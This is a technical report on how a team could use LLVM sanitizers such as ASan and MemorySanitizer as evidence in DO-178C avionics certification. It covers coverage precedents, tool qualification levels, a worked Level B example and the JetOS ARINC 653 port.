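Rapita Systems, which sells tools for measuring both source and object code coverage, explained in *Does DO-178C require object code structural coverage?* (2014) that neither is enough by itself at Level A. A team that measures source coverage must also analyse any object code that can't be traced to the source, and make a safety case for its instrumentation. Object code is closer to what runs on the aircraft, but a team that measures its coverage must still show that the tests exercise all the original source code, because the compiler may have optimised some of it away.

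The two kinds of coverage can also demand different tests. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, showed that taking every branch in the object code is not generally equivalent to MC/DC. The runway finder's search decision shows why. Suppose the programmer writes it in this order:

```c
if ((low || test_mode) && valid)
    search();
```

C stops evaluating a decision as soon as the result is certain, so the compiled program can test the three conditions with separate branches. Three tests are enough to take every branch in both directions:

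- With the aircraft high and test mode off, the search does not run.
- With the aircraft low and a valid image, the search runs.
- With the aircraft high, test mode on and an invalid image, the search does not run.

None of these tests shows that test mode can start a search. If the programmer had forgotten to include `test_mode` in the decision, all three results would be the same. MC/DC requires a fourth test, with the aircraft high, test mode on and a valid image, and that test would reveal the omission.

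Source code coverage is not always better than coverage of the object code or executable. Chilenski and Kurtz considered every way a function could be present or missing in the high-level requirements, design, source code, object code and executable. Of the 32 combinations, 30 could indicate a problem. Each of the three levels of coverage had an advantage in four of these, and none had an advantage in the other 18. They concluded that the three levels are equivalent in theory because each is incomplete. In practice, the results depend on the programming language, the compiler and the quality of the tools.

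Authorities have accepted object-code coverage under conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an industry clarification that allows it if analysis shows it is equivalent to source coverage. They warn that this analysis is usually not trivial and that the authority should review it early. In its 2011 proposal, EASA asks for at least as many test cases as source coverage would need, all derived from requirements, and for evidence for every assumption about the compiler. It also warns that compilers can behave unpredictably when they optimise aggressively.

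Certification authorities have also accepted, for Level A, a workflow that uses one tool to trace source code to object code and another to analyse data and control coupling. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska developed the tools to verify an Airbus control system and describe them in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*.

A sanitizer result applies to an intermediate form of the program, not to the source code or the final executable. The compiler adds ASan's checks to this form before it generates the machine code. ASan can therefore miss an error that the compiler introduces later or only in the flight build. The team would have to find such an error through its tests of the flight build and, at Level A, its analysis of untraceable object code.

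### Authority documents on test builds

The 2018 FAA order does not mention sanitizers or instrumented code. Its closest statement concerns environmental qualification tests, in which manufacturers sometimes load special-purpose software on the equipment. The manufacturer must verify and validate this software, control its configuration and include it in the inspection of the test setup. The FAA therefore accepts some tests with software that will never fly, but these tests evaluate the equipment, and the runway team wants evidence about the software itself.

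The order's omission of this topic is weak evidence of the FAA's position. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the order as active, but the order is much shorter than the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), which it replaced. The FAA deleted 12 chapters because it had moved their topics to two circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, or no longer wanted to cover them. The team should check both circulars when it writes its plans.

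EASA's memoranda are older and have less authority. EASA describes its certification memoranda as non-binding. It issued the first version in August 2011 for DO-178B projects and proposed the second in October 2013 for projects under AMC 20-115C, which AMC 20-115D has since replaced.

The 2013 proposal does not mention sanitizers or instrumented code either. EASA removed the section on test environments, citing coordination with FAA policy. It also removed the section on object-code coverage because DO-178C had clarified the subject. Its earlier advice to justify every difference is therefore good engineering practice but not a current EASA requirement.

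In its comments on the 2011 proposal, QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, asked EASA to rule out certification credit for aspects of the target hardware when applicants use simulation. EASA refused and continued to let applicants identify the differences between the simulation and the target and explain why they are acceptable.

The 2013 proposal also contains the most relevant statements about memory errors. EASA describes a typical test for stack use, in which engineers fill the stack with a known pattern and then run tests that force the software to use as much of the stack as possible. Wherever the pattern remains, the software did not overwrite the memory. Like a sanitizer, this test prepares memory in advance to make a problem visible, but it does not change the program's layout.

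For Level A, EASA doubted that calculations alone could rule out a stack overflow in flight, since a hardware fault or memory corruption might cause one. It asked applicants to consider monitoring the stack continuously. Applicants who do monitor it must write requirements for the monitor and for the software's response, and verify both. EASA was therefore willing to consider run-time memory checks in the flight build, a different use from the runway team's.

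The remaining public material is advisory. DO-248C clarifies DO-178C without adding requirements, and public descriptions of it do not mention sanitizers. According to Santhanam and colleagues, the previous edition answers questions about the purpose of structural coverage and whether developers can measure it on object code. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of authority specialists, published position papers on object code, but these are not official guidance. Rapita Systems reports that one of them, CAST-12, is no longer publicly available.

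The runway team therefore has no statement from the authorities accepting or rejecting its plan. It should also expect questions, because the FAA lists proposals for novel software methods as a factor in how many reviews a project receives.

### How far the coverage precedent applies to sanitizers

Engineers use coverage probes to record which code ran and so judge their tests, whereas they use sanitizers to find memory errors in the software itself. DO-178C has objectives for structural coverage, so the purpose of a coverage result is clear, but the runway team must explain which objective its sanitizer result supports.

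Comparing outputs is also less informative for a sanitizer. If both builds produce the same outputs, the added checks probably did not disturb the program, but the outputs would also match if someone had switched the checks off by mistake. The team needs separate evidence that the sanitizer detects errors when run in the team's setup, for example from small programs that each contain a deliberate error.

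Coverage vendors already do something similar. In *How do I demonstrate the safe use of instrumented source code analysis?* (2015), Rapita Systems describes two sources of evidence for its coverage tool. The company runs purpose-built test programs to check that its instrumentation does not change their behaviour, and the applicant compares instrumented and ordinary builds of the real application. Someone also has to check that the test programs include every type of code construct that the tool instruments in the application. Rapita acknowledges that the compiler might still add code related to the instrumentation that no test exercises.

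ASan's effect on memory layout makes the analogy with coverage tools harder to defend. A coverage tool adds code and some data, but ASan moves the program's objects apart and delays the reuse of freed memory, which changes the memory behavior the team wants to investigate.

A good reply to this objection is that whether an access is outside its object usually depends on the source code and the input, not on where the compiler placed the object. If the runway finder writes a seventeenth byte into a 16-byte array, that is an error in every layout, and the layout determines only whether anyone notices. As long as both builds follow the same path with the same values, an error that ASan finds in one is also present in the other.

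The reply is weaker when ASan reports no errors. If the program depends on timing, uninitialised memory or thread order, the two builds may follow different paths, and ASan checks only the path taken by the instrumented build. Matching outputs make such a difference less likely but cannot exclude it. The team could strengthen its case by logging the same intermediate values in both builds, provided that the logging stays in the flight build or the team also compares the flight build with and without it.

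When ASan reports an error and stops the program, the test has no final result to compare, and each fix produces new versions of both builds. The final evidence should therefore come from a complete set of tests run on one version of the source code without any ASan reports, because clean results from different versions would not show that any one version passed every test.

Most of the method used for coverage also applies to sanitizers. The team can test an instrumented copy, keep the flight build's results separate, explain the differences and control both configurations. It should run the sanitizer on the complete program as well as on individual components. EASA typically expects coupling coverage to be measured on the final program build, because it checks how components interact. The same interactions can cause memory errors, for example when one component passes an image that is too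 wide for another component's buffer.

If a coverage tool cannot monitor the whole program at once, Hayhurst and colleagues suggest instrumenting different parts in turn, running all the tests each time and combining the results. This could help the runway team if a fully instrumented build does not fit in memory.

A team that instruments half the files in one build and the rest in another can combine the coverage results, because a statement that ran in either build counts as covered. Combining ASan results this way can miss errors, because the compiler adds redzones around global variables only in the files it instruments. Suppose code in one file writes past the end of a global array defined in another. If the team instruments only the first file, the compiler adds a check on the write, but the array has no redzone. If the team instruments only the second file, the array has a redzone,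 but nothing checks the write. ASan could therefore report no error in either run.

The team can solve this by dividing the files into three groups and instrumenting two groups at a time. Over three runs, every pair of files is instrumented together at least once, and no build has the full overhead.

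## Choosing which credit to claim and qualifying the tool

The runway team also has to decide how much credit to ask the authority to give for the sanitizer run. It could claim no credit and use the sanitizer only to find bugs. It could submit the results as supporting evidence, alongside reviews and analyses that it still carries out in full. Or it could use the results to replace part of that work, which is the hardest claim to justify.

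### Finding bugs without credit

The easiest choice is to run the sanitizer during development, fix whatever it finds and claim no certification credit for it. Because no DO-178C objective then depends on the results, the team does not have to qualify the sanitizer, and the certification plan needs at most a line listing it among the development tools.

If ASan finds an out-of-bounds write after the source code has come under formal change control, the team still has to file a problem report and handle the error like any other, because the flight build contains the same source code.

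This decision is also hard to change later, because a year of clean runs is weak evidence if nobody recorded how the builds were configured. A team that might want credit should keep those records from the start.

### Supporting evidence

Here the team completes all its usual reviews, analyses and tests, and also submits the sanitizer results. These are relevant to objective 6 in DO-178C's Table A-5, which concerns the accuracy and consistency of the source code, and to objectives 2 and 4 in Table A-6, which concern how robustly the executable object code handles abnormal inputs. The flight build still has to satisfy the two Table A-6 objectives by itself.

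The certification plan should name each objective, describe the activities that satisfy it and explain what the sanitizer adds. The team should also ask the authority to agree that each objective would still be met without the sanitizer results. If so, the sanitizer has not reduced any required activity, and the team has a good case that it needs no qualification.

If the reviews leave a gap and the team relies partly on sanitizer results to fill it, the team has to show that the sanitizer is trustworthy, because meeting the objective now depends on it. For example, a static analyser might be unable to determine whether 12 array accesses stay within bounds, so the team uses sanitizer results to help decide.

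### Replacing part of the reviews

The team might want to stop checking array bounds in source code reviews, on the grounds that ASan checks them. The evidence for Objective 6 in Table A-5 would then come partly from the test runs.

In AC 20-115D, the FAA advises applicants who want to simulate a software model instead of reviewing and analysing it. They should identify every review objective they plan to satisfy by simulation, alone or combined with reviews, and justify in detail how the simulation "fully satisfies" each one. Reviews and analyses must cover the other objectives. This advice applies only to models, but the runway team could set out its proposal in the same way.

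ASan would probably fail that test. A reviewer who reads a copying loop can conclude that no image width makes it overflow, whereas ASan checks only the widths in the test cases.

A narrower replacement is easier to defend. Suppose engineers fill the memory around each buffer with a known pattern and inspect the pattern by hand after every robustness test. ASan could replace that inspection and would also catch invalid reads, which leave the pattern intact. The plan would have to describe the old inspection, show that ASan detects everything the inspection could, and state which reviews continue unchanged.

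### When a tool needs qualification

Developers have to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that qualifying the tool replaces systematically checking its output.

This rule affects a sanitizer's error reports and clean runs differently. An engineer can verify an error report by looking at the line of code it identifies. The team wants to use clean runs as evidence, but a clean run gives the engineer nothing to look at.

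Section 12.2.2 of DO-178C has three criteria for classifying tools:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing other verification or development activities.
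- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the applicant claims credit only for the activity that the tool automates.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least.

| Criterion that the tool meets | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
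| Criterion 2 (could miss an error, and other activities are cut back) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 (could miss an error, and nothing else is cut back) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can fall under Criterion 2 or Criterion 3, depending on what the applicant claims. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes DO-178C's verification activities as a series of filters for errors. A code checker meets Criterion 3 if the applicant uses it only to show that source code follows the coding standard. A claim under Criterion 2 removes one of the other filters, so DO-178C requires more confidence in the tool at Levels A and B.

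ASan adds instructions only to the test build, so it cannot introduce an error into the airborne software and does not meet Criterion 1. The same compiler may also produce the flight build, but the team verifies that build by testing it. At worst, a test-only sanitizer can miss an error. If the team claims credit only for the memory checks made during the tests, the sanitizer meets Criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at every software level.

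If the team uses the results to cut back its source code reviews, Criterion 2 probably applies. The argument that ASan automates the reviewer's check of array bounds is weak, because the reviewer examines source code for all inputs and ASan examines one running program. The FAA expects its engineers to check that the developer has assigned the correct TQL for the way the tool is used, so the team should settle this question in the plan.

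The choice of criterion affects whether a developer should requalify a verification tool previously qualified under DO-178B. If the new use needs TQL-5, the FAA allows the developer to continue with the old qualification process. If it needs TQL-4, the developer should requalify the tool under DO-330.

### Leaving the checks in the flight build

If the sanitizer's checks stayed in the flight build, its output would be part of the airborne software, so Criterion 1 would apply. A Level B runway finder would then need a sanitizer qualified to TQL-2. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator under this criterion takes about as much effort as the airborne software itself.

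The team could avoid qualifying the tool by verifying its output, as developers normally do with compilers. The team would then have to verify the added checks along with the rest of the program, and show that any runtime library on the aircraft meets the standard for Level B.

### Qualifying an LLVM sanitizer

Pothon points out that a team can qualify a tool to TQL-5 without any data from the tool's developer. This matters for ASan because LLVM is an open-source project and doesn't sell qualification documents. Most of the TQL-5 objectives are in DO-330's Table T-0, which covers the user's work: establishing the need for qualification, writing requirements for the tool, installing it, and checking that it meets both those requirements and the project's needs.

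**Operational requirements.** The Tool Operational Requirements describe what the user needs the tool to do. They should be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, according to a clarification by FAS (2020), the Forum for Aeronautical Software. "ASan shall detect buffer overflows" is not accurate, because ASan misses some of them. A better requirement for the runway team would be:

> When instrumented code reads or writes 1, 2, 4 or 8 bytes, and the access starts in the redzone after a global array, the tool shall stop the program before the access and report the address.

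The team would also state the size of the smallest redzone in its configuration and list the errors the tool does not have to detect. The requirements can leave out tool functions the team does not use. For example, if the runway finder never frees memory, the team does not need to qualify ASan's checks for freed memory.

DO-330 also requires the team to define the tool's operating environment. For most tools this is a workstation, but with ASan the compiler adds the checks on a workstation and the runtime library operates on the computer that runs the tests. The team has to test the two parts together.

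For each class of error in the requirements, the team writes seeded-error tests, which are small programs that each contain one deliberate error. Suppose the team claims that ASan detects accesses past the end of a global array, past the end of a local array and before the start of a local array. Testing each with reads and writes of four sizes takes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 programs. Each should be paired with a program that makes the nearest valid access, to check that ASan does not raise a false alarm, which brings the total to 48.

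The team should compile these programs with the same options it uses for the runway finder and confirm that the faulty access is still present in the compiled program. C does not define the result of an out-of-bounds access, so the optimiser may remove the access, leaving ASan with nothing to detect.

Small programs cannot show that the team has set up the sanitizer correctly for the real application. DO-330 separately requires the user to validate the tool by checking that it meets the project's needs as well as its written requirements. The team could do this by planting errors in a copy of the runway finder, such as by removing the check on image width, and running the ordinary tests. ASan could miss that error if the copying function is in a precompiled library, even if all 48 small tests had passed.

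The team has to fix the versions and options of the compiler and runtime library. According to Pothon, a later project can reuse a qualification unchanged only if the tool version, requirements and operating environment are the same and the project needs the same TQL or a less demanding one. If the workstation changes, the user must do a limited analysis. A new LLVM version changes the tool itself, so the team must work out what to verify again. LLVM releases a major version about every six months, so it makes sense to choose one and keep it for the whole test campaign.

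**Known defects.** At every TQL, DO-330 requires an analysis of whether the tool's known problems affect its operational requirements. Pothon notes that this may be difficult without data from the vendor. ASan has an advantage here because it is open source and LLVM's defect reports are public. The team can list the open ASan reports for its version, decide which could affect the runway finder, and narrow its claim if necessary.

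*Dynamic Analysis of ARINC 653 RTOS* explains that LLVM's sanitizers need runtime support from the target platform. The support code can be in C or C++, and the compiler inserts the checks, so a port needs no extra assembly code. But a team that adapts the runtime library to an avionics operating system may be the only user of that version. ASan's long record on Linux would then be weak evidence about the adapted library. The seeded-error tests have to run with the adapted library, preferably on the target computer.

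### If the claim needs TQL-4

Qualifying ASan at TQL-4 would be much harder. The team would need requirements for all of the tool's functions, evidence that the tool meets those requirements, and more detail about its architecture. A commercial vendor might supply this material. DO-330 allows applicants to fill gaps in the data for an off-the-shelf tool, but for ASan the team would have to reconstruct requirements for a compiler pass and a large runtime library that other people wrote.

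Pothon describes two ways around the problem. The applicant can reduce the claim and qualify the tool to TQL-5, or it can start at TQL-5, keep every review, and record what each activity finds. If the records show that a review never finds an error, the applicant can use this service history to propose dropping the review and raising the tool to TQL-4. The second option is slow for the runway team, and the records would have to cover errors that tests are unlikely to trigger, since reviews are most useful for finding those.

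Another option is to run two dissimilar tools instead of qualifying one. DO-330 mentions this as an alternative method but does not define what credit it earns, and Pothon warns in a separate paper that certification authorities may therefore give different answers. Clang's ASan and GCC's ASan would not be convincingly dissimilar, because they share most of their runtime library.

### The FAA's tests of coverage tools

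An FAA-sponsored study provides good evidence that teams should test a verification tool before trusting it. Santhanam and colleagues identified 31 commercial coverage tools, then built a prototype test suite to check whether such tools measured coverage as DO-178B required. The suite contained 165 small Ada test cases: 27 for statement coverage at Level C, 23 for decision coverage at Level B and 115 for MC/DC at Level A.

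They ran the suite on two commercial tools that avionics developers were using and on one that Boeing had built for itself. They found anomalies in all three tools, which they did not name. The table shows their total results across the levels. The number of tests varies because the researchers revised or added some tests too late to run them on every tool.

| Result | Tool X | Tool Y | Tool Z |
|---|---|---|---|
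| Tests run | 158 | 146 | 156 |
| Correct | 120 | 75 | 122 |
| Reported coverage that the test had not achieved | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Failed to report coverage that the test had achieved | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Wrong because of a documented limitation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Other, including crashes | 14 | 30 | 7 |

A coverage tool's most dangerous error is to report coverage that the tests have not achieved, because the team will then stop looking for missing tests. A sanitizer makes the equivalent error when it fails to report an invalid memory access.

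These figures do not show how often the tools were wrong in ordinary use. The researchers chose tests for situations where they expected errors, although they still found the number of errors "somewhat surprising". They used a restricted evaluation copy of Tool Y, which crashed in 18 tests. Some results in the "other" row were not errors, because those tests only identified which version of MC/DC a tool used. The study is also almost 20 years old and is not FAA policy.

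The results for Tool Z are the most relevant to sanitizers. It never reported false coverage in the Level C tests, but it did in 19 of the 106 Level A tests, so good results for one kind of check did not predict good results for another. Similarly, the runway team cannot test ASan only on heap overflows and assume that it handles local arrays equally well.

Many of the difficulties came from unclear definitions. For example, an Ada procedure can return without an explicit return statement, and engineers could disagree about whether statement coverage includes that implicit return. "Buffer overflow" is just as unclear. An engineer who assumes that it includes a write from one field of a structure into the next, which ASan does not detect, might overstate what a clean run proves. The team should define each class of error by the accesses it includes and excludes before writing any tests.

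The results of a sanitizer test suite would be easier to check, because a script can usually detect whether ASan stopped the program at the expected access. Santhanam and colleagues had to read the coverage reports by hand because each tool used its own format.

### Tools with qualification evidence

No vendor appears to offer a DO-330 qualification kit for ASan or any other tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. Even with a kit, an applicant would still have to qualify the tool for the specific system and state its intended use in that system's certification plan. Vendors supply supporting evidence, but Rapita Systems cautions that it generally does not cover every feature of a tool.

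The closest precedent for qualified instrumentation is Rapita Systems' *DO-178B/C qualification kit*. The company classifies its coverage and timing tools under Criterion 3 at TQL-5 and offers evidence for projects up to Level A. The company says the kit covers the step that adds probes to the code, so users do not have to review the instrumented code. A sanitizer kit would need similar evidence.

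LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists separate packs in the company's kit for programming rules, structural coverage, data and control coupling, assembler coverage and unit testing, but none specifically for run-time memory errors.

Qualification material exists for tools that find memory errors without running the program. MathWorks' *Using Qualified Tools in a DO-178C Development Process* describes a kit for a static analyser that checks for invalid pointers and out-of-bounds array indexes. Between 2014 and 2016, with the FAA's encouragement, NASA also paid for simulated qualifications of several tools because developers had rarely qualified tools of this kind. One was CodeHawk, a static analysis engine, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. These exercises produced public examples of the documents a team would need, but did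 not give any tool certification credit.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explores a way to avoid qualifying a complicated tool. The tool produces a proof of its result, a separate program checks the proof, and the team qualifies only the checker. This method does not work for ASan, because a clean run produces no proof to check.

### A worked example at Level B

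Suppose the safety assessment assigns the runway finder to Level B. The team runs a static analyser on the source code, but it cannot determine whether 12 array accesses in the image-handling code stay within bounds. An engineer reviews all 12 and concludes they are safe. The team wants sanitizer results to support that conclusion.

1. **Write the claim.** For the 12 listed accesses, the specified tests produced no ASan report on the instrumented build, and the flight build passed the same tests. The team makes no claim about other accesses or other inputs.
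2. **Choose the objective.** The claim supports objective 6 in Table A-5, alongside the static analysis and the engineer's review.
3. **Determine the TQL.** The team relies on the absence of reports without checking it by other means, so it proposes to qualify ASan. The engineer still reviews every access and the flight build still undergoes every test, so Criterion 3 and TQL-5 apply.
4. **Agree the plan.** The team puts the claim, the criterion and the TQL in its certification plan and obtains the authority's agreement before the formal tests.
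5. **Select the tests.** For each access, the team uses the smallest valid image, the largest valid image and one that is slightly too large, which makes 36 tests. Each test traces to a requirement, including a requirement to reject images that are too large.
6. **Run the tests.** The team runs all 36 on both builds and explains any differences.

The last two tests for each access are the most useful. The largest valid image will probably trigger an ASan report if the engineer has made an off-by-one mistake, and the slightly larger image should trigger one if the check on image size is wrong.

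The evidence would include the following:

| Evidence | Contents | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plan | Claim, objective, criterion, TQL and the reviews that continue | Records what the authority agreed to |
| Tool Operational Requirements | Error classes, access sizes, environment and limitations | Defines what a clean result means |
| Tool test results | The 48 small programs and the errors planted in a copy of the runway finder | Shows that ASan works in this setup |
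| Known-problem analysis | Relevant LLVM defects and the team's response to each | Shows whether defects limit the claim |
| Configuration records | Source version, tools, options and unchecked code for both builds | Allows someone to repeat the tests |
| Analysis and review records | The analyser's output and the engineer's reasoning for each access | Provides the main evidence for the objective |
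| Flight-build results | Expected and actual outputs of the 36 tests | Shows that the approved executable passes |
| Sanitizer results | Outputs and logs from the same tests | Shows that ASan reported no errors |
| Comparison of the builds | Every difference and its explanation | Links the sanitizer results to the flight build |
| Coverage results | Statements and decisions that the tests exercised | Shows that all 12 accesses ran |

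The coverage results also count towards objectives 6 and 7 in Table A-7 (decision and statement coverage), but the sanitizer does not satisfy either objective.

The FAA asks applicants to submit only a small set of documents, including the certification plan, and to make the rest available on request.

If ASan reports an error at one of the 12 accesses, the team has to fix that line and repeat the tests. The engineer had judged that access to be safe, so the team should also find out why and review the other 11 again.

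If the authority refuses the credit, the team could add an explicit bounds check before each of the 12 accesses so that the static analyser can confirm they are safe. With so few accesses, doing this from the start might well be cheaper than qualifying ASan. Qualification is easier to justify if the analyser leaves hundreds of accesses undecided, or if the team can reuse the same compiler, runtime library and tool tests on several projects.

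## Running sanitizers under an ARINC 653 operating system

LLVM's developers wrote its sanitizers mainly for desktop and server operating systems, where a program can request more memory while it runs, finish late without breaking anything, and print an error report before it exits. An ARINC 653 operating system imposes fixed memory and time windows, so the runway team has to adapt both the sanitizer and the test system before running its tests.

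The most detailed public example is JetOS, a real-time operating system for civil aircraft. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS) in Moscow develops it with GosNIIAS, Russia's state research institute for aviation systems. Vitaly Cheptsov and Alexey Khoroshilov of ISP RAS ported ASan, MemorySanitizer and UBSan to JetOS and described the work in *Dynamic Analysis of ARINC 653 RTOS with LLVM*, first presented at a conference in 2018.

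### The JetOS prototype

JetOS was still a prototype at the time, with about 40,000 lines of C. About 15,000 of those were in the kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps the partitions apart. The developers planned to try out ideas in the prototype and then write a production version under the full certification process. Changes, including fixes for errors that a sanitizer finds, are much cheaper in the prototype because DO-178C would require the developers to justify and log every change to controlled code and repeat the verification.

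The code had an onboard configuration intended for aircraft and a ground configuration for debugging, training, instrumentation and other tasks never performed in flight. The runway team wants the same separation between its flight build and its instrumented build.

The project also prohibited user-configurable compiler optimisations and non-standard language extensions. The ban on optimisations probably makes an instrumented build easier to compare with an ordinary one, because the compiler rearranges less of the code. However, the project's existing build system used GCC tools and the sanitizers came with Clang, so the two builds would come from different compilers.

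### Choosing the sanitizers

Cheptsov and Khoroshilov first considered tools outside LLVM, such as Valgrind, which is popular on Linux. To use these tools, they would have had to move the JetOS code into a simulated Linux environment, which would have taken extra work and missed bugs in the original code. LLVM's sanitizers were easier to port to JetOS.

They decided against three of LLVM's tools:

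- **LeakSanitizer** finds memory that a program allocates and never frees. JetOS assigns memory statically, so onboard code has no leaks of this kind.
- **SafeStack** protects released software from stack overflows. It makes only a small subset of ASan's checks, and thorough avionics testing reduces its value. It would also have added processor time and verification work.
- **Control Flow Integrity** mainly checks C++ features, such as conversions between classes, and C++ is uncommon in onboard software.

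A team with a lot of C++ code might decide differently about the last one. ThreadSanitizer and libFuzzer, which generates test inputs automatically, were secondary goals.

Clang can block sanitizers on a processor or operating system that LLVM doesn't officially support, even if the runtime library would work there. The JetOS developers avoided this by compiling it as if it were a Linux program, with patches that allowed the sanitizers on every processor type. They reused LLVM's runtime libraries for applications where possible and used other versions in the kernel, including a UBSan library from NetBSD. A team that wanted credit for both kernel and application results would have to run its seeded-error tests on each library.

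### Fitting the sanitizers into fixed memory

A sanitizer cannot request shadow memory during a test if the partition's memory is fixed. JetOS could already reserve memory for each process in advance, so the developers used the sizes of these reservations to calculate how much shadow memory ASan would need.

Suppose the runway finder's partition has 64 MB. ASan's shadow memory takes another 8 MB. MemorySanitizer uses one shadow byte for every byte, so it needs another 64 MB. If the test computer can give the partition at most 100 MB, ASan brings the total to 72 MB and leaves 28 MB for redzones and larger code, but MemorySanitizer brings it to 128 MB, which does not fit. The JetOS developers had enough memory on their hardware and did not need a more compact design.

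Static allocation also removes some of the errors that ASan normally detects. A JetOS application cannot return memory to the operating system, so use-after-free errors can occur only in memory that the application manages itself.

The developers also made ASan stricter. The usual version checks the heap, global variables and the stack, and generally treats other memory as valid. Because the developers controlled the whole software package, they could mark all memory as off limits except known areas, such as shared memory, configuration data and the addresses that control hardware devices. This should catch a stray write into unused memory, which the usual version could miss. However, ASan will miss errors if the list of permitted areas includes too much, and it will report valid accesses as errors if the list leaves out a device's addresses.

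### Slowing the clock

Timing was the main problem. ASan typically halves a program's speed, so a real-time task may overrun its window and fail the test for reasons unrelated to memory errors.

Cheptsov and Khoroshilov divided the timer's output by a constant so that time appeared to pass more slowly, for example at half speed. This was usually enough, but they also had to change some timeouts individually because the twofold slowdown is an average and some code paths slow down much more.

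An example with invented numbers shows why both changes were necessary. Suppose one of the runway finder's tasks takes 6 ms in the flight build and has a 10 ms window. With the clock at half speed, that window lasts 20 ms of real time.

| Build and clock | Slowdown | Real time for the task | Real length of the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight build, normal clock | None | 6 ms | 10 ms | Finishes |
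| Instrumented build, normal clock | 2× | 12 ms | 10 ms | Overruns by 2 ms |
| Instrumented build, half-speed clock | 2× | 12 ms | 20 ms | Finishes |
| Instrumented build, half-speed clock, heavily checked path | 3.5× | 21 ms | 20 ms | Overruns by 1 ms |

The team can find the clock factor it needs by calculating this for each path and taking the largest result:

clock factor = (normal task time × slowdown) / normal window

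For the heavily checked path, this gives (6 × 3.5) / 10 = 2.1. The team could slow the clock by at least this factor, or keep the factor at 2 and extend the time limit for this task only.

A slower clock can also hide a real timing error. Suppose another path takes 11 ms in the flight build, so it overruns its 10 ms window. It makes few memory accesses, so ASan slows it by only 1.5 times, to 16.5 ms. That fits into the instrumented build's 20 ms window, so the test would pass despite the overrun in the flight build.

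The JetOS developers accept this limitation. They write that "the reliability of the timing tests has to be given up" and that the ability to reproduce failures matters instead. They list how to predict the overhead and keep it the same on every run as an open research question.

The rest of the test equipment has to slow down too. Suppose the camera sends an image every 40 ms and the runway finder gets one window every 40 ms. With the clock at half speed, the windows are 80 ms apart in real time, so two images arrive for each one. ARINC 653 partitions receive messages through sampling ports or queuing ports. A sampling port provides only the latest message, so the runway finder would miss every other image. A queuing port stores messages in order, so the queue would fill up. The team can avoid both problems by playing recorded images at half speed, but it may not be able to slow down a real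 camera.

### Finding uninitialised data

MemorySanitizer conflicted with a common practice in safety-critical software: programmers often give a variable a reserved value when they don't yet know its real one. The program must not treat the reserved value as valid data or pass it to external functions. If a programmer forgets to assign the real value, the program at least behaves the same way every time.

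If a variable is initialised to a reserved value, MemorySanitizer cannot detect that the program later forgot to assign it a real one, because the variable has already been written to. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov therefore used a separate tool to remove the reserved values from the source code before compiling it. Changing MemorySanitizer to recognise the reserved value would have stopped it from tracking individual bits precisely, and would have caused compatibility problems with uncertified prototype software that might also recognise the value.

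This solution weakens the link to the flight build, because the two builds no longer have the same source code. Suppose the runway finder's position starts at a reserved value of −9999 and a bug leaves it unchanged after a failed search. The flight build always reports −9999, while the instrumented build may report whatever was in memory. A MemorySanitizer report would still identify a real mistake. To use a clean run as evidence, the team would also have to show that the removal tool deleted only the reserved values, for example by checking a list of every changed line. The team could still run ASan and UBSan on the original source code.

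System calls, in which an application asks the kernel to do something, needed extra work as well. When the kernel writes its answer into the application's memory, it can cause the same false reports as an uninstrumented library, so the developers added annotations to each call. For a call that returns the status of a thread, they work as follows:

1. Before the call, MemorySanitizer checks that the application has initialised the thread number it is passing to the kernel.
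2. The kernel looks up the thread and writes its name, entry point and status into the application's memory.
3. If the call succeeds, the annotation marks those three results as initialised.

Without the condition in step 3, the annotation would mark the results as initialised even after a failed call, and MemorySanitizer would miss an application that used them. The team should therefore review the annotations as carefully as the list of code that the sanitizer does not check.

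Structures caused false alarms because compilers often leave padding between fields to align them, and a program has no reason to initialise those bytes. A check on the whole structure can report this padding as an error, so the developers had to write checks for individual fields.

The team also didn't want to fill safety-critical source code with optional sanitizer commands, so they added the commands through templates for generated code, through wrappers around selected functions, and by patching copies of selected files just before compilation. This keeps the onboard source code clean, but the team has to record more differences between it and the code built with sanitizers.

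### The errors that the port revealed

One of the two errors the developers describe was a long-standing bug in the assembly code for one of the supported boards. The bug had never had a visible effect, but UBSan exposed it because it caused undefined behaviour in C code. Although sanitizers do not check assembly directly, they can sometimes reveal an error in it through its effect on C code.

The other error was a mismatch in requirements between editions of ARINC 653. The service GET_MY_ID returns a process's own identifier. In earlier editions, the main process had no identifier, so the service could return the error INVALID_MODE. The fourth revision of Part 1 introduced the value MAIN_PROCESS_ID for this case. One of the checks added for MemorySanitizer showed that the prototype did not reflect this change. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov acknowledge that the complaint was not entirely fair,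 because nobody had fully coordinated the editions used for the prototype and its tests.

They conclude that sanitizers may find few errors in this kind of software, but that those errors can be remarkably hard to find by other means. Two examples offer only modest support for this. The paper does not give the total number of errors or tests, and does not compare the sanitizers with code review or static analysis on the same code. Comparing the prototype with the new edition of the standard might also have revealed the GET_MY_ID problem.

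### The developers' claims about DO-178C

The paper links the sanitizers to the testing methods in section 6.4.3 of DO-178C. It says that ASan uncovers stack corruption, partition violations, data corruption and invalid parameters, and that MemorySanitizer checks that variables and parameters have valid values. This fairly describes errors that the tools can help tests find, but the paper calls them objectives, which they are not.

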